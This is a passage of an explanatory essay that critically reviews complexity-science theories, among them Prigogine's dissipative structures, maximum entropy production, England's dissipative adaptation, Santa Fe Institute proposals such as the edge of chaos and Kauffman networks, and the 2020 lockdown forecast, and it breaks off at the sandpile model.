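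Without that knowledge, the signals are much harder to interpret. Variance can rise because the weather becomes more variable, and a large enough shock can push a system into a new state without warning. Sonia Kéfi and colleagues (2013) showed that recovery also slows before some changes that involve no jump. When Duncan O'Brien and colleagues (2023) tested the methods on plankton records from lakes around the world, most indicators did no better than chance, and few of the abrupt changes were the kind the theory describes.

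The dispute is sharpest over the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north. Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen (2023) inferred from sea-surface temperatures since 1870 that it would probably collapse around the middle of this century, with a 95 percent range of 2025 to 2095. They assumed that the circulation was approaching a fold and that the temperatures tracked its strength. Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues (2024) repeated this kind of calculation with different temperature records and ways of filling gaps, and obtained dates from 2050 to 8065. The fold may still be the right model, but the uncertainty is too large for it to yield a useful date.

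## Dissipative structures and maximum entropy production

Catastrophe theory needs a potential, a quantity that falls until the system settles. Many systems that depend on a steady flow of energy have no obvious potential. From the 1940s, the Belgian chemist Ilya Prigogine looked for a thermodynamic quantity that could play the same role. His main candidate was entropy production, the rate at which a process generates thermodynamic entropy.

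### Order in a heated fluid

Thermodynamic entropy roughly measures how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with what an observer can see of a system. Heat that crosses a boundary at absolute temperature T carries entropy equal to the heat divided by T. Suppose 100 watts enter a layer of oil through its base at 310 K and leave through its surface at 300 K. Entropy enters at 0.323 watts per kelvin and leaves at 0.333, so the layer produces about 0.011 watts per kelvin. Entropy production can't be negative, by the second law of thermodynamics. The oil can still become more orderly if it exports entropy faster than it receives and produces it.

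When the temperature difference is small, heat passes by conduction through the oil, which stays still. A warm blob near the base is lighter than its surroundings and tends to rise, but viscosity and heat loss hold it back. Above a certain temperature difference, buoyancy overcomes both, and the layer divides into regular cells of rising and sinking fluid, which disappear when the heating stops. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Press release* (1977) on Prigogine's Nobel Prize in Chemistry gives hexagonal convection cells as the best-known dissipative structure, his term for order that exists only in exchange with its surroundings.

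Convection carries more heat than conduction at the same temperature difference, so entropy production rises when convection cells form. That increase doesn't explain why they form. In 1916, Lord Rayleigh calculated the threshold for convection from buoyancy, viscosity and heat conduction, without using entropy production. Later work showed that surface tension was the main cause of the motion in the thin fluid layers where Henri Bénard first studied the hexagonal cells in 1900.

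### Prigogine's minimum

Prigogine's first general result, from 1945, is that a system close to equilibrium produces the least entropy in its steady state. Close to equilibrium, each flow is proportional to the force that drives it, which for heat is the difference in inverse temperature, 1/T, between two places. For example, two identical metal bars might connect a hot reservoir to a cold one, with a small block between the bars. The forces on the bars, X₁ and X₂, add up to a fixed total, say 10 units. In suitable units each flow equals its force, so entropy production, the sum of each flow times its force, is X₁² + X₂². A split of 8 and 2 gives 68, while 5 and 5 gives 50, the lowest possible value. The even split is also the only one at which heat leaves the block as fast as it enters, which makes it the steady state.

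The theorem requires fixed conditions at the boundary and flows proportional to forces, with constant coefficients. Where several flows interact, the first force must also affect the second flow as much as the second force affects the first flow, a symmetry that the chemist Lars Onsager had established near equilibrium. Without these conditions the result can fail even for two bars. If the second bar's flow is the cube of its force and the forces add up to 2, the flows balance when both forces are 1, and entropy production is then 2. Forces of 1.165 and 0.835 would give only 1.84. Kay (2003), in *Some common slipups*, also doubts that living systems satisfy the assumption of local equilibrium, which is that each small region is close to equilibrium internally.

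Prigogine and Paul Glansdorff then proposed a stability criterion for states far from equilibrium. A small disturbance changes the entropy, and the quadratic part of that change is negative under local equilibrium. If this part always moves back toward zero, the disturbance is dying away and the state is stable. Otherwise, the state could be stable or unstable.

The criterion can't show what an unstable state turns into. For this, Prigogine and René Lefever used the rate equations of an imaginary reaction, published in 1968 and later named the Brusselator. One raw material turns into X, a second turns X into Y, two molecules of X and one of Y make three of X, and X also decays. If the raw materials stay at concentrations a and b, and every rate constant is 1, the concentrations x and y obey

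dx/dt = a − (b + 1)x + x²y

dy/dt = bx − x²y.

Both rates are zero at x = a and y = b/a. Small disturbances from this state die away if b is less than 1 + a² and grow if b is greater. With a = 1 and b = 3, X multiplies until it has used up most of the Y, then X declines while Y builds up again, and the cycle repeats. If X and Y also diffuse at sufficiently different speeds, the mixture can form stationary stripes or spots. Some real reactions also oscillate, though through different steps, including one that Boris Belousov discovered in the 1950s. The Brusselator's threshold of 1 + a² can be found from the rate equations without calculating entropy production.

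### Life, cities and societies

Prigogine applied the idea far beyond chemistry. In *Order Through Fluctuation* he promised examples from "biological aggregation and animal societies". The Nobel presentation speech, as quoted by the University of Texas, added city traffic and the growth of cancer cells. His colleague Peter Allen used variants of the logistic equation to model cities in which jobs and residents attract each other.

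Such models can be useful, and they share equations with chemistry, but the thermodynamics contributes little to them. A city does need a constant supply of energy and food, and calling it a dissipative structure restates that need. Whether a suburb grows, however, depends on rents, roads and employers, and Allen's equations contained those influences, not entropy.

### The objections

In 1974 the chemist Joel Keizer and the physicist Ronald Fox questioned whether the stability criterion held far from equilibrium, using a reaction whose stability they could also work out from its rate equations. Glansdorff, Prigogine and Nicolis (1974) replied that Keizer and Fox had misunderstood the Brussels group's work. The argument was still going on when Fox (1980) denied, in *The “excess entropy” around nonequilibrium steady states*, that the quadratic term is a Liapunov function, meaning a quantity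 that moves steadily toward an extreme value as the system settles.

A related criterion has lasted, but it is weaker than a minimum principle. *Extended Local-Equilibrium Thermodynamics from Chemical Jump Processes* explained in 2026 that when external conditions are fixed, the part of the change in entropy production due to changing forces is never positive. The part due to changing reaction rates can have either sign, so total entropy production may rise or fall.

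In 1975 the physicist Rolf Landauer raised another difficulty. A theory should predict which of two locally stable states a system will usually occupy, but Landauer showed that conditions in those two states aren't enough to determine this. For example, random jolts might occasionally knock a particle over the pass between two valleys. Heating the slope between the first valley and the pass makes the particle leave that valley more often, so it spends more time in the second. But conditions at the bottom of both valleys, where the particle spends nearly all its time, haven't changed, so measuring entropy production there wouldn't explain the shift.

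Philip Anderson and Daniel Stein compared dissipative structures with crystals in 1987. Equilibrium physics explains why a crystal is rigid and lasts. Anderson and Stein found no comparable theory for dissipative structures and doubted that such structures were stable enough to explain life. The pattern of convection cells, for example, depends on the walls of the container and can become chaotic. *The world beyond physics* (2022) names the lack of such a theory as one reason Prigogine's peers did not accept dissipative structures as a paradigm for living systems.

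Prigogine claimed less than some of this criticism suggests. In their 1984 book *Order Out of Chaos*, he and Isabelle Stengers wrote that far from equilibrium there is no universally valid law from which a system's overall behavior follows, and that each system has to be studied separately. Their position defends the chemistry well, but it gives up the general principle that would have justified extending the theory to societies. Physicists have largely stopped searching for such a principle and instead study particular equations of motion. *On Principles of Emergent Organization* (2023) argues that the theory of pattern formation "exactly supplants" the thermodynamic theory that dissipative structures were meant to provide.

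### The opposite proposal

Other researchers have proposed that systems driven by a flow of energy settle into the state with the greatest entropy production. In 1975, the climate scientist Garth Paltridge applied an idea of this kind to the flow of heat from the tropics to the poles.

A model with two boxes shows how it works. Sunlight alone would keep a warm box at 300 K and a cold box at 260 K. Winds and currents carry F units of heat between them, and each unit cools the warm box by one kelvin and warms the cold box by one. The temperatures are then 300 − F and 260 + F, and entropy production is

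F/(260 + F) − F/(300 − F) = F(40 − 2F) / [(260 + F)(300 − F)].

The denominator varies by only half a percent between F = 0 and F = 20, so the numerator determines the shape of the curve. The numerator rises from 0 at F = 0 to 150 at F = 5 and 200 at F = 10, then falls to 150 at F = 15 and 0 at F = 20, where the boxes are equally warm. The curve peaks near F = 10, where the temperatures are 290 K and 270 K and heat transport has reduced the gap between them from 40 degrees to 20.

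The model also shows why the maximum doesn't contradict Prigogine's minimum. Suppose the flow is k times the temperature gap, so F = k(40 − 2F). Each value of k allows one steady state, with F = 3.3 when k is 0.1 and F = 10 when k is 0.5. Prigogine's theorem takes coefficients such as k as given and compares a steady state with unsteady ones, whereas Paltridge compared steady states with different values of k. *The maximum entropy production principle and linear irreversible processes* (2010) likewise treats the contradiction as only apparent. There are also several maximum principles, which *Fact-Checking Ziegler’s Maximum Entropy Production Principle beyond the Linear Regime* (2013) calls a collection of principles "that do not necessarily match with each other".

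### Earth, Mars and Titan

Lorenz (2025), in *The Lucky Engine*, applies a similar model to Earth, where the low latitudes absorb about 300 watts per square meter and the high latitudes about 170. With no heat transport and no greenhouse effect, their temperatures would be about 270 K and 234 K. Winds and currents could do the most mechanical work at a heat flow of about 32 watts per square meter, and entropy production peaks at nearly the same flow. The temperature difference at that flow is again about half what it would be without transport, and Earth's actual heat flow is close to this. But Paltridge had reached the principle more or less by trial and error while trying to reproduce Earth's climate, so the agreement on Earth could not count as a prediction.

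Mars and Saturn's moon Titan offered a better test. Climate modelers generally assumed that heat transport is proportional to atmospheric pressure. Titan is small, rotates slowly and has an atmosphere denser than Earth's, all of which should make heat transport efficient. *Latitudinal Temperature Contrasts on Titan and the Principle of Maximum Entropy Production* (Lorenz, Lunine and colleagues, 2000) put the expected temperature difference between low and high latitudes at about 0.01 K, but observations from Voyager 1 suggested about 3 K. *Titan, Mars and Earth* (Lorenz, Lunine and colleagues, 2001) reported that the usual assumption fails by orders of magnitude on both Mars and Titan, and that the principle of maximum entropy production does much better.

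Titan is the strongest evidence for the principle of maximum entropy production. Paltridge had developed the principle for Earth, it left no transport coefficient to adjust, and it could easily have failed on Titan. The Voyager data were already twenty years old, so the result was not an advance prediction. Mars is less convincing, since ordinary models with very little transport can reproduce most of its climate. Low transport alone would make the winter poles too cold, but carbon dioxide freezing there releases heat that keeps the temperature near 150 K.

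Meteorologists objected that the principle ignores an atmosphere's density and a planet's rotation, which affect how much heat the winds can carry. Lorenz now accepts that the principle holds only if at least one possible pattern of flow has low enough friction to reach the maximum. A planet with a very thin atmosphere or very fast rotation may have no such pattern, so a forecaster has to know something about the planet's winds before relying on the principle.

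### A derivation that failed

In 2003 and 2005 Roderick Dewar tried to derive the principle using a method of Edwin Jaynes, which selects the probabilities with the highest Shannon entropy that still agree with what is known. Dewar applied it to the possible histories of a system instead of its possible states. *A discussion on maximum entropy production and information theory* (2007) used a simple model to show that such arguments can yield a minimum as well as a maximum. Grinstein and Linsker, in *Comments on a derivation and application of the “maximum entropy production” principle* (2007), showed that an error invalidates Dewar's derivation far from equilibrium, where flows are no longer proportional to forces and a new principle was needed. They also rejected Dewar's claim that the principle explains self-organized criticality.

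In 2009, Dewar tentatively suggested that maximum entropy production is a way of turning physical assumptions into predictions, rather than a physical principle. On this view, if a prediction fails, the assumptions are wrong and the method is unaffected. The method may still be useful in this form, but no experiment can confirm or refute it as a law of nature.

### The maximum principle in 2025 and 2026

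Lorenz, one of the principle's leading advocates, wrote in 2025 that it had "yet to find a secure footing". He offered a new argument based on counting. Heat can travel by large circulations with little friction, by small eddies with a lot, or by mixtures of the two. When Lorenz listed possible mixtures and kept those in which friction roughly balances the work the winds can do, most lay near maximum entropy production. A planet that moves among these mixtures would therefore usually be near the maximum. This makes the principle a matter of probability, which seems more reasonable than a law with no exceptions. But the result depends on how much time the planet spends in each mixture. Lorenz assumed equal times in one example and called the range of flows in another "entirely arbitrary".

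Han, Kataman-Kustwan and Bezryadin (2026) report a laboratory test in *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production*. They suspended silver particles in alcohol and applied a voltage through a fixed resistor, and the particles formed a conducting bridge between the electrodes. When they connected two such samples in parallel, usually only one formed a bridge, and entropy production in the other fell almost to zero. Entropy production in the whole circuit approached the calculated maximum, which the team interprets as the selection of the most efficient path.

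Ordinary circuit theory can explain most of this. Suppose a 10-volt source is in series with a 1-ohm resistor and a sample. At a constant temperature, entropy production is proportional to the heat generated. If the sample's resistance is 9 ohms, the circuit generates 10 watts, 9 of them in the sample. At 1 ohm it generates 50 watts, with 25 in the sample, and at 0.1 ohms about 91 watts, with 8 in the sample. Any process that lowers the sample's resistance therefore brings the circuit closer to its maximum of 100 watts. The drop from 9 ohms to 0.1 also cuts the voltage across a second sample in parallel from 9 volts to 0.9, so a second bridge is unlikely to form. The bridge itself forms because an electric field makes metal particles attract one another. As Han and colleagues point out, a maximum principle has to specify which system's entropy production it means. Here, as the sample's resistance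 falls, heat in the sample peaks and then declines, while heat in the whole circuit keeps rising.

Han and colleagues acknowledge that the principle is not generally accepted, but suggest that it may drive the growth of civilizations' energy use. Sawada, Daigaku and Toma (2025), in *Maximum Entropy Production Principle of Thermodynamics for the Birth and Evolution*, consider the principle essential for understanding life from its origin to the formation of societies. *External Entropy Production and Human Evolution Toward Multi-Body Life* extended this account in 2026 to the human brain, which supposedly evolved to increase the entropy people produce outside their bodies. Engines and air conditioning do generate entropy, but to test the claim about the brain, someone would need to show that it predicts something about human evolution that ordinary natural selection does not.

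At least one group has become more cautious. *Enzyme Catalytic Parameters and Evolution Across the Dissipation Plane*, also from 2026, admits that its authors once claimed to have applied the principle to photosynthesis without proof that the maximum they were looking for always exists.

### Exact results far from equilibrium

Physicists have found some laws that do hold far from equilibrium. In 1997 Christopher Jarzynski derived one for a system that starts in equilibrium with surroundings at temperature T. An experimenter then changes the system by a fixed procedure, such as stretching a molecule. The work W varies from run to run because the molecule is jiggling. Let D be the work the same change would take if done infinitely slowly, and let k be Boltzmann's constant. However fast the experimenter pulls, the average of e^(−W/kT) over all runs equals e^(−D/kT).

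Gavin Crooks proved a related result in 1999. The probability that a run requires work W, divided by the probability that the reversed procedure returns the same amount, is e^((W−D)/kT). For example, suppose D is zero, the procedure is the same in reverse, and each run either takes or returns exactly kT of work. Taking work is then e, or about 2.72, times as likely as returning it, so the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. Jarzynski's average is 0.73/2.72 + 0.27 × 2.72, which equals 1, as his equality requires when D is zero. Runs take 0.46kT of work on average, consistent with the second law, although about a quarter of them return work.

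Carlos Bustamante and colleagues tested both relations by unfolding and refolding single RNA molecules with laser tweezers, and both held. The relations apply to any material that meets their conditions, which include surroundings at a constant temperature, a start in equilibrium, and microscopic motion that obeys the same laws in reverse. An experimenter can check most of these before measuring any work. The relations are universal laws, but they compare a process with its reversal and don't determine which of several processes will happen.

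### England's dissipative adaptation

The physicist Jeremy England tried to draw conclusions about life from this kind of result. His *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (2012) derived a minimum for the heat a self-replicating system must release. The faster the system copies itself and the longer the copies last, the harder the process is to reverse and the more heat the system must release. He estimated that an *E. coli* bacterium releases less than three times the minimum. An RNA molecule that doubles every hour and has a half-life of four years would need to release at least 7 kilocalories per mole, and the reaction supplies about 10. DNA is far more durable and would need to release 16, so it could not replicate as fast by the same reaction.

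Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, accepts England's framework but not this use of it. The minimum depends on how often a copy turns back into the exact ingredients it came from. Organisms die and molecules break down by other routes, which have no fixed relation to replication. England assumed that breakdown is faster than reversal and used the breakdown rate instead. But under some conditions, RNA can revert in about a minute per nucleotide, whereas England used four years for breakdown. Using the rate at which *E. coli* actually die gives a minimum more than 40 billion times smaller than England's estimate of the entropy a dividing cell produces, which makes it practically useless as a limit.

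England's second proposal attracted more attention. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, argued that matter driven by an outside energy source tends to organize itself into states that it reaches by reliably absorbing and dissipating energy. That year England told *Quanta Magazine* that it would not be surprising if light shining on random atoms for long enough produced a plant. The paper's argument starts from Crooks's result but takes steps that the paper calls heuristic. In its final formula, the odds of one outcome over another depend on average heat, fluctuations in heat, the number of arrangements in each outcome, and how easily each can revert. More heat favors an outcome only if the other terms don't cancel its effect.

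*Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines* (2019) concludes from the same relation that systems are more likely to follow trajectories with higher dissipation. But *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) points out that a path can be much likelier than its own reversal without being likelier than other paths from the same start. For example, a path that releases 10kT of heat is about 22,000 times as likely as its reversal, while one that releases 1kT is only 2.7 times as likely. Yet the first path might happen once in a million attempts and the second once in ten.

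In some simulations, driven particles adapt by absorbing more energy, but this is not a general rule. In 2021 England and colleagues tested a different idea on a small swarm of robots with flapping arms. As they predicted, the swarm spent most of its time in arrangements where the flapping caused the least random movement. They based this prediction on the randomness of the robots' motion, not on the amount of energy the robots dissipated.

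## Complex adaptive systems at the Santa Fe Institute

Prigogine's theory treated a city, like a heated fluid, as order sustained by a flow of energy. The Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico concentrated on systems whose parts also learn or evolve. Its founders came mostly from the nearby Los Alamos National Laboratory and included the chemist George Cowan and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann. German, in *Conception to birth*, traces the idea for the institute to 1956, when Cowan was the only scientist in a discussion of literature at the Aspen Institute. Pines (1988), in *Original Foreword to the 1988 edition of Emerging Syntheses in Science*, describes two founding workshops in October and November 1984, each of which began with Gell-Mann explaining the concept.

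Holland defined a complex adaptive system as one with many components, or agents, that interact and adapt or learn. In an economy, the agents might be firms that copy whatever sells. In an immune system, they are cells that multiply when they recognize an invader. A hurricane doesn't qualify, because its parts interact but don't adapt or learn. The definition identifies a class of systems but includes no principle that they obey. Researchers at the institute and their associates proposed several such principles, and three were specific enough to test.

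### The edge of chaos

The first proposal came from work on cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells that all change state at once, each according to its own state and those of its neighbors. A rule table lists the next state for every possible neighborhood. If each cell is 0 or 1 and responds to itself and the three neighbors on each side, the table has 2⁷ = 128 entries, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible rules.

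Christopher Langton ordered the rules by a number he called λ, which for two-state cells is the share of entries in the table that produce a 1. *Computation at the Edge of Chaos* (Langton, 1990) describes what happened as λ rose in a ring of 128 cells with four states each, where λ is the share of entries that lead to any state except one chosen resting state. The pattern settled down within about 10 steps at λ = 0.2, after about 60 at 0.4, and after almost 1,000 at 0.45. At still higher values, the cells soon looked random.

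Langton argued that a computer must store, transmit and modify information. A frozen pattern can't transmit anything, and a chaotic one scrambles whatever it stores. He therefore expected computation to arise near the transition between order and chaos, and suggested that life might have begun there too.

Norman Packard tested the idea with a genetic algorithm, a program that scores a population of candidate solutions, discards the worst and replaces them with mutated combinations of the others. His candidates were rules for updating a row of two-state cells. The task was to turn every cell to 1 if the row started with more 1s than 0s, and to 0 if it started with fewer. This is difficult because each cell's update depends only on nearby cells, not the whole row. After 100 generations, the rules had clustered around λ = 0.24 and λ = 0.83, close to the two transitions he had located at about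 0.25 and 0.80. Packard concluded that evolution favors rules near the edge of chaos.

Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield (1993), in *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos*, ran a similar experiment 30 times, but their rules clustered around λ values of 0.43 and 0.57, with none near the transitions. They also showed why good rules for this task should have λ close to 1/2. The task treats 0s and 1s alike, but a rule with a low λ produces more 0s than 1s, so it will turn some majorities of 1s into minorities and then give the wrong answer. An older rule, which three mathematicians had designed for another purpose, has a λ of exactly 1/2. It scored 0.98 out of 1, while the best evolved rules reached 0.95.

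Mitchell and colleagues could not explain Packard's result, partly because they could not get all the settings he had used. Their experiment removed the main evidence for the claim, but it didn't show that the claim is false for every kind of computation. It also showed that λ, which predicts how rules behave on average, can be quite wrong about a particular rule. The mathematicians' rule, for example, behaves in an orderly way even though it lies in the middle of the supposedly chaotic range.

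Some later evidence is more favorable. In 2004 Nils Bertschinger and Thomas Natschläger found that simulated neural networks did best on certain tasks near a transition to chaos. Their finding supports a much narrower claim than Langton's, about particular networks and tasks. Melanie Mitchell called the edge of chaos "a moving target", telling Horgan that its advocates had responded to criticism by changing its definition.

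### Kauffman's gene networks

The biologist Stuart Kauffman had begun work on the second proposal in 1969, long before the institute existed. His model has N genes, each either on or off. Each gene receives inputs from K others, chosen at random, and responds to them according to a randomly chosen rule. All the genes update together. Because the number of states is finite and each state leads to exactly one other, the network must eventually repeat itself. The state or cycle of states it ends up in is called an attractor. Suppose there are only two genes and each copies the other. If both are on, they stay on, and if both are off, they stay off. If only one is on, they swap at every step. This network therefore has three attractors.

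The behavior of large networks depends on K, the number of inputs each gene has. Flipping one input of a random rule changes the output half the time. Each gene is an input to K others on average, so flipping it changes about K/2 genes at the next step. Disturbances die out if K is 1 and spread if K is 3. At K = 2, each change causes one further change on average, and the network is critical, meaning it lies on the boundary between order and chaos.

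Kauffman interpreted each attractor as a cell type, since a nerve cell and a liver cell have the same genes but keep different ones active. In his simulations of critical networks, the number of attractors grew roughly as the square root of the number of genes. Biologists in the early 1990s commonly estimated that humans had 100,000 genes, which gives about 316 attractors, and counted about 250 cell types. The agreement suggested that the number of cell types might follow from the statistics of random networks, whatever the individual genes do.

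The square-root growth Kauffman found was an artifact of sampling. A network of 100 genes has about 10³⁰ states, and Kauffman had started each network from at most 200 of them, so he missed attractors that few starting states lead to. He and Joshua Socolar later revised the estimate to faster than linear growth, according to *Insights from number theory into the critical Kauffman model with connectivity one* (2023). *The Number of Attractors in Kauffman Networks* (Samuelsson and Troein, 2003) then proved that the number of attractors grows faster than any power of N. In large networks, the average number of three-step cycles grows as N to the power 1/3. The exponent is 1 for cycles of five steps, 3 for seven and 31 for eleven, and for any given power of N, cycles of some length grow faster. When Samuelsson and Troein used only 100 starting states per network, they also found square-root growth.

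*Number of attractors in the critical Kauffman model is exponential* (2023) proves that in critical networks where each gene has a single input, the number of attractors grows as about 1.213ᴺ, where N is the number of genes. Every ten additional genes multiply the number of attractors by about seven, which is far too fast to match the number of cell types.

The biological figures in the comparison changed as well. Humans have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, and the square root of that number is about 141. Biologists have also raised their counts of cell types, and a 2023 atlas of the human brain alone distinguished 461 clusters of cells and more than 3,000 subclusters. The number of cell types depends on how finely biologists divide these clusters, so even a correct formula for the number of attractors would be hard to test against it.

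Konstantin Klemm and Stefan Bornholdt offered a reasonable defense of the model in 2005. They pointed out that most of the extra attractors exist only because all the genes update at exactly the same time, which doesn't happen in a cell. When they allowed slight differences in timing, the number of surviving attractors grew more slowly than N in the networks they could simulate. This makes it plausible again that attractors correspond to cell types, but it doesn't restore the square-root growth or the match with human cells.

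Kauffman's assumption that real gene networks are critical has done better. *Ensembles, Dynamics, and Cell Types* (2019), which Kauffman co-wrote, cites measurements of gene activity in macrophages, a kind of immune cell, in which similar starting states neither converged nor diverged. *Intrinsic noise and deviations from criticality in Boolean gene-regulatory networks* (2016) lists similar findings for yeast and several bacteria, along with other analyses that are also compatible with more orderly networks. Kauffman had proposed criticality decades before such data existed, so this comes fairly close to a successful prediction.

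The explanation is probably different from Kauffman's. *Logic and connectivity jointly determine criticality in biological gene regulatory networks* (2018) examined 66 published models of gene circuits and found that they were near-critical, although many had numbers of inputs at which a random network would not be. Scrambled networks that kept the models' local wiring and logic reproduced their behavior better than networks that matched only overall averages. This suggests that evolution has selected the details, whereas Kauffman had hoped to show how much order arises without selection. Biologists built the 66 models to reproduce known behavior, so they are less direct evidence than measurements.

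Shalizi, who worked at the institute from 1998 to 2002, discusses Kauffman's main book in his notebook page *Complexity (and/or "Complex Systems")* (1997). He still considers the book extremely important, but writes that many of its ideas, including the edge of chaos, "did not pan out".

### The Royal Road

The third proposal was Holland's explanation of why genetic algorithms work. He held that they find short, successful combinations of features, which he called building blocks, and then join blocks from different candidates into better solutions. He considered building blocks important in complex adaptive systems generally.

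In *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, Mitchell, Holland and Forrest describe a test that should have been ideal for this process. Each candidate was a string of 64 binary digits, divided into eight blocks of eight. A block earned 8 points if all its digits were 1 and nothing otherwise, so the maximum score was 64. The researchers called the problem a Royal Road because they expected it to lead the genetic algorithm straight to the solution. They expected simpler methods to do badly, since a block with seven correct digits scored no better than one with none.

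The genetic algorithm needed 61,334 evaluations on average to find the solution. Two standard hill-climbing methods never found it within 256,000, but a third needed only 6,179. That method flips one random digit at a time and keeps the change unless the score falls. It succeeded because keeping changes that don't affect the score lets it continue flipping digits until a block happens to be complete.

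Its speed is easy to calculate. Completing one block by random flips takes about 301 evaluations. With eight blocks, only one flip in eight falls in any given block, and as more blocks are completed, more flips are wasted on finished ones. The expected total is 301 × 8 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/8), or about 6,550, close to the observed figure.

The genetic algorithm was slow mainly because of hitchhiking. When one string completed a block, its descendants took over the population, carrying along whatever 0s the string had elsewhere. This eliminated useful variety in the other blocks. Hitchhiking also happens in living populations. John Maynard Smith and John Haigh showed in 1974 that a useless gene variant can spread because it sits near a favorable one on a chromosome, and geneticists have since found traces of this in many species. The algorithm and the organisms do share this mechanism,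 but it hinders the process Holland had emphasized.

Mitchell and colleagues also calculated that an ideal genetic algorithm, one that recognized every completed block and never lost one, would need only about 700 evaluations. No real algorithm can do this, because it would have to know in advance which blocks matter. But they could see from the calculation what to change. On a later problem with 128 digits and weaker selection, the genetic algorithm reached an intermediate level faster than the hill-climber and about twice as often, though neither solved the whole problem within a million evaluations. Holland's explanation therefore holds under some conditions, and his own group did much of the work to identify them.

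### From a unified theory to "problem-solving matter"

By 1995 the institute was famous, but Horgan found that several people close to it doubted that a unified theory was possible. Jack Cowan, a mathematical biologist at the University of Chicago who had helped found the institute, complained of "tremendous hype". He also described a "reminiscence syndrome", in which researchers see that a simulation resembles something in nature and immediately treat it as a model of that thing. He suggested that the institute's major discovery so far was that "it's very hard to do science on complex systems". Maynard Smith called artificial life, the attempt to create lifelike behavior in computers, "basically a fact-free science". Mitchell, a former student of Holland's, said of a unified theory, "I don't even know what that would mean."

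Two Nobel laureates, Herbert Simon and Philip Anderson, had more general reasons for doubt. Simon thought that most people who talked about such theories had been "infected with mathematics", and predicted a bust. Anderson sat on the institute's board, and his 1972 essay "More Is Different" had inspired many complexity researchers. He believed in broad principles such as those of thermodynamics, but warned against assuming that a principle that works at one level will work at every level.

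The economist Brian Arthur blamed the press for the exaggerated claims, telling Horgan, "Ninety percent of it came from journalists." Journalists may well have added to them, but Holland had promised general principles in his own lecture, and Langton had published his speculation about the origin of life in a scientific paper.

Horgan also overreached when he cited an argument by the philosopher Naomi Oreskes and colleagues that nobody can verify a numerical model of a natural system, because knowledge of such systems is always incomplete. That is also true of weather models, whose forecasts are still useful. The better objection to many of the institute's simulations was that nobody had compared them with data.

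Sebastian Grauwin and colleagues looked for universal principles in the field's literature in *Complex Systems Science* (2012), mapping about 215,000 articles by the references they shared. They found that computational techniques and adaptations of the idea of self-organization to specific systems, rather than a universal theory, gave the field its coherence.

The institute's president, David Krakauer, still wants general principles. In an interview about his book *The Complex World*, *David Krakauer reflects on the foundations and future of complexity science* (Middlebrooks, 2025), he defines the subject as "problem-solving matter" and describes four pillars: entropy, evolution, dynamics and computation. Asked whether the goal is to connect fields or unify them, he says it is a bit of both. He objects to people who mistake the field for its methods, and thinks the field is "right at the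 beginning".

Krakauer, like Holland, defines what to study without predicting what researchers will find. He does offer a useful test of whether a simplified description is good enough. A doctor can diagnose sickle-cell disease from the letters of a DNA sequence without considering the chemistry, because each letter reliably stands for the same molecule. In his view, the "cooperators" and "defectors" of game theory fail this test because they don't correspond to any stable state of a person's mind. But researchers have to apply the test to each description separately, so a success in genetics doesn't justify a description in economics.

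### Forecasting the 2020 lockdown

The institute's tools have had clearer successes than its general principles. Agent-based models simulate many individuals or firms that follow simple rules, and related models do the same for whole industries. A group that included Doyne Farmer, of Oxford and the Santa Fe Institute, used an industry model to forecast how the first Covid-19 lockdown would affect the British economy.

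*In and out of lockdown* (Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues, 2021) divides the economy into 55 industries and simulates it day by day. Each industry orders what it needs to meet the previous day's demand, plus a fraction of the gap between its stocks and their target level. This adjustment is negative feedback, since it moves stocks back toward the target. If an input runs out or too few employees can work, production falls. This reduces wages, orders to suppliers and deliveries to customers.

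Estimating how much a missing input would limit production was difficult. Input-output tables record what each industry buys from every other, and a common method assumes that an industry needs all of these inputs in fixed proportions. Under that assumption, closing restaurants would shut down steel mills, because steel companies buy restaurant meals. Other common methods allow too much substitution, letting a mill replace iron with energy or even restaurant meals. The group asked industry analysts which inputs each industry could do without for two months, and allowed only the essential ones to limit production.

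*Production networks and epidemic spreading*, published on May 21, 2020, forecast that British GDP in the second quarter would be 21.5 percent below its level at the end of 2019. The later official estimate was a fall of 22.1 percent. The median forecast by other institutions and financial firms had been 16.6 percent, and the Bank of England's was 30 percent.

This was an advance prediction that could easily have failed. Severe shocks combined with fixed recipes would have made the simulated economy collapse almost completely, while mild shocks and easy substitution would have produced too small a recession. But a single total can be right partly by luck. The forecast for individual industries was off by 14 percentage points on average, and even the revised model failed for air transport and vehicle manufacturing. When Pichler and colleagues tried alternative versions with hindsight, though,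 none did much better than the original on the total.

Other evidence comes from more ordinary times. In 2023 Sebastian Poledna and colleagues reported that an agent-based model of the Austrian economy could compete with standard forecasting methods. *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (2026) describes a newer model with 64 sectors. When hotels close in this model, their suppliers lose orders and their former employees spend less in every other sector. Nobody programmed these effects individually. They follow from the purchases recorded in the economy's input-output tables. Using the method in ecology would require comparable data, starting with measurements of what each species eats.

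## Self-organized criticality, scale-free networks and disputed power laws

Langton's cellular automata reach the border between order and chaos only if someone picks suitable rules. In 1987 the physicists Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld published a model that reaches a similar border without such tuning. They called this self-organized criticality (SOC) and thought it might explain why power laws turn up in so many places. In 1999 two other physicists proposed a different common origin for the power laws they saw in networks. Critics of both proposals have asked whether the power laws are there and, if so, how much they reveal about causes.

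### The sandpile model

The model is a square grid onto which grains fall one at a time, each landing on a random site. When a site holds four grains, it topples and passes one to each of its four neighbors. At the edge of the grid, the grains for missing neighbors fall off. A toppling may bring a neighbor up to four grains, so that it topples too. All the topplings set off by one grain make up an avalanche, and the next grain lands only after the avalanche has stopped.

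Suppose a three-by-three grid holds 1, 3, 2 in the top row, 2, 3, 3 in the middle row and 0, 2, 1 in the bottom row. A grain lands on the center, which now holds four and topples. This raises the site above it and the site to its right to four, so both topple, and together they raise the top right corner from two to four. It topples too, and the avalanche ends. Four sites have toppled and four grains have fallen off the grid, which now holds 2, 1, 0 in the top row, 3, 2, 1 in the middle row and 0, 3, 2 in the bottom row. If the same grain had landed on the bottom left corner, nothing would have toppled.

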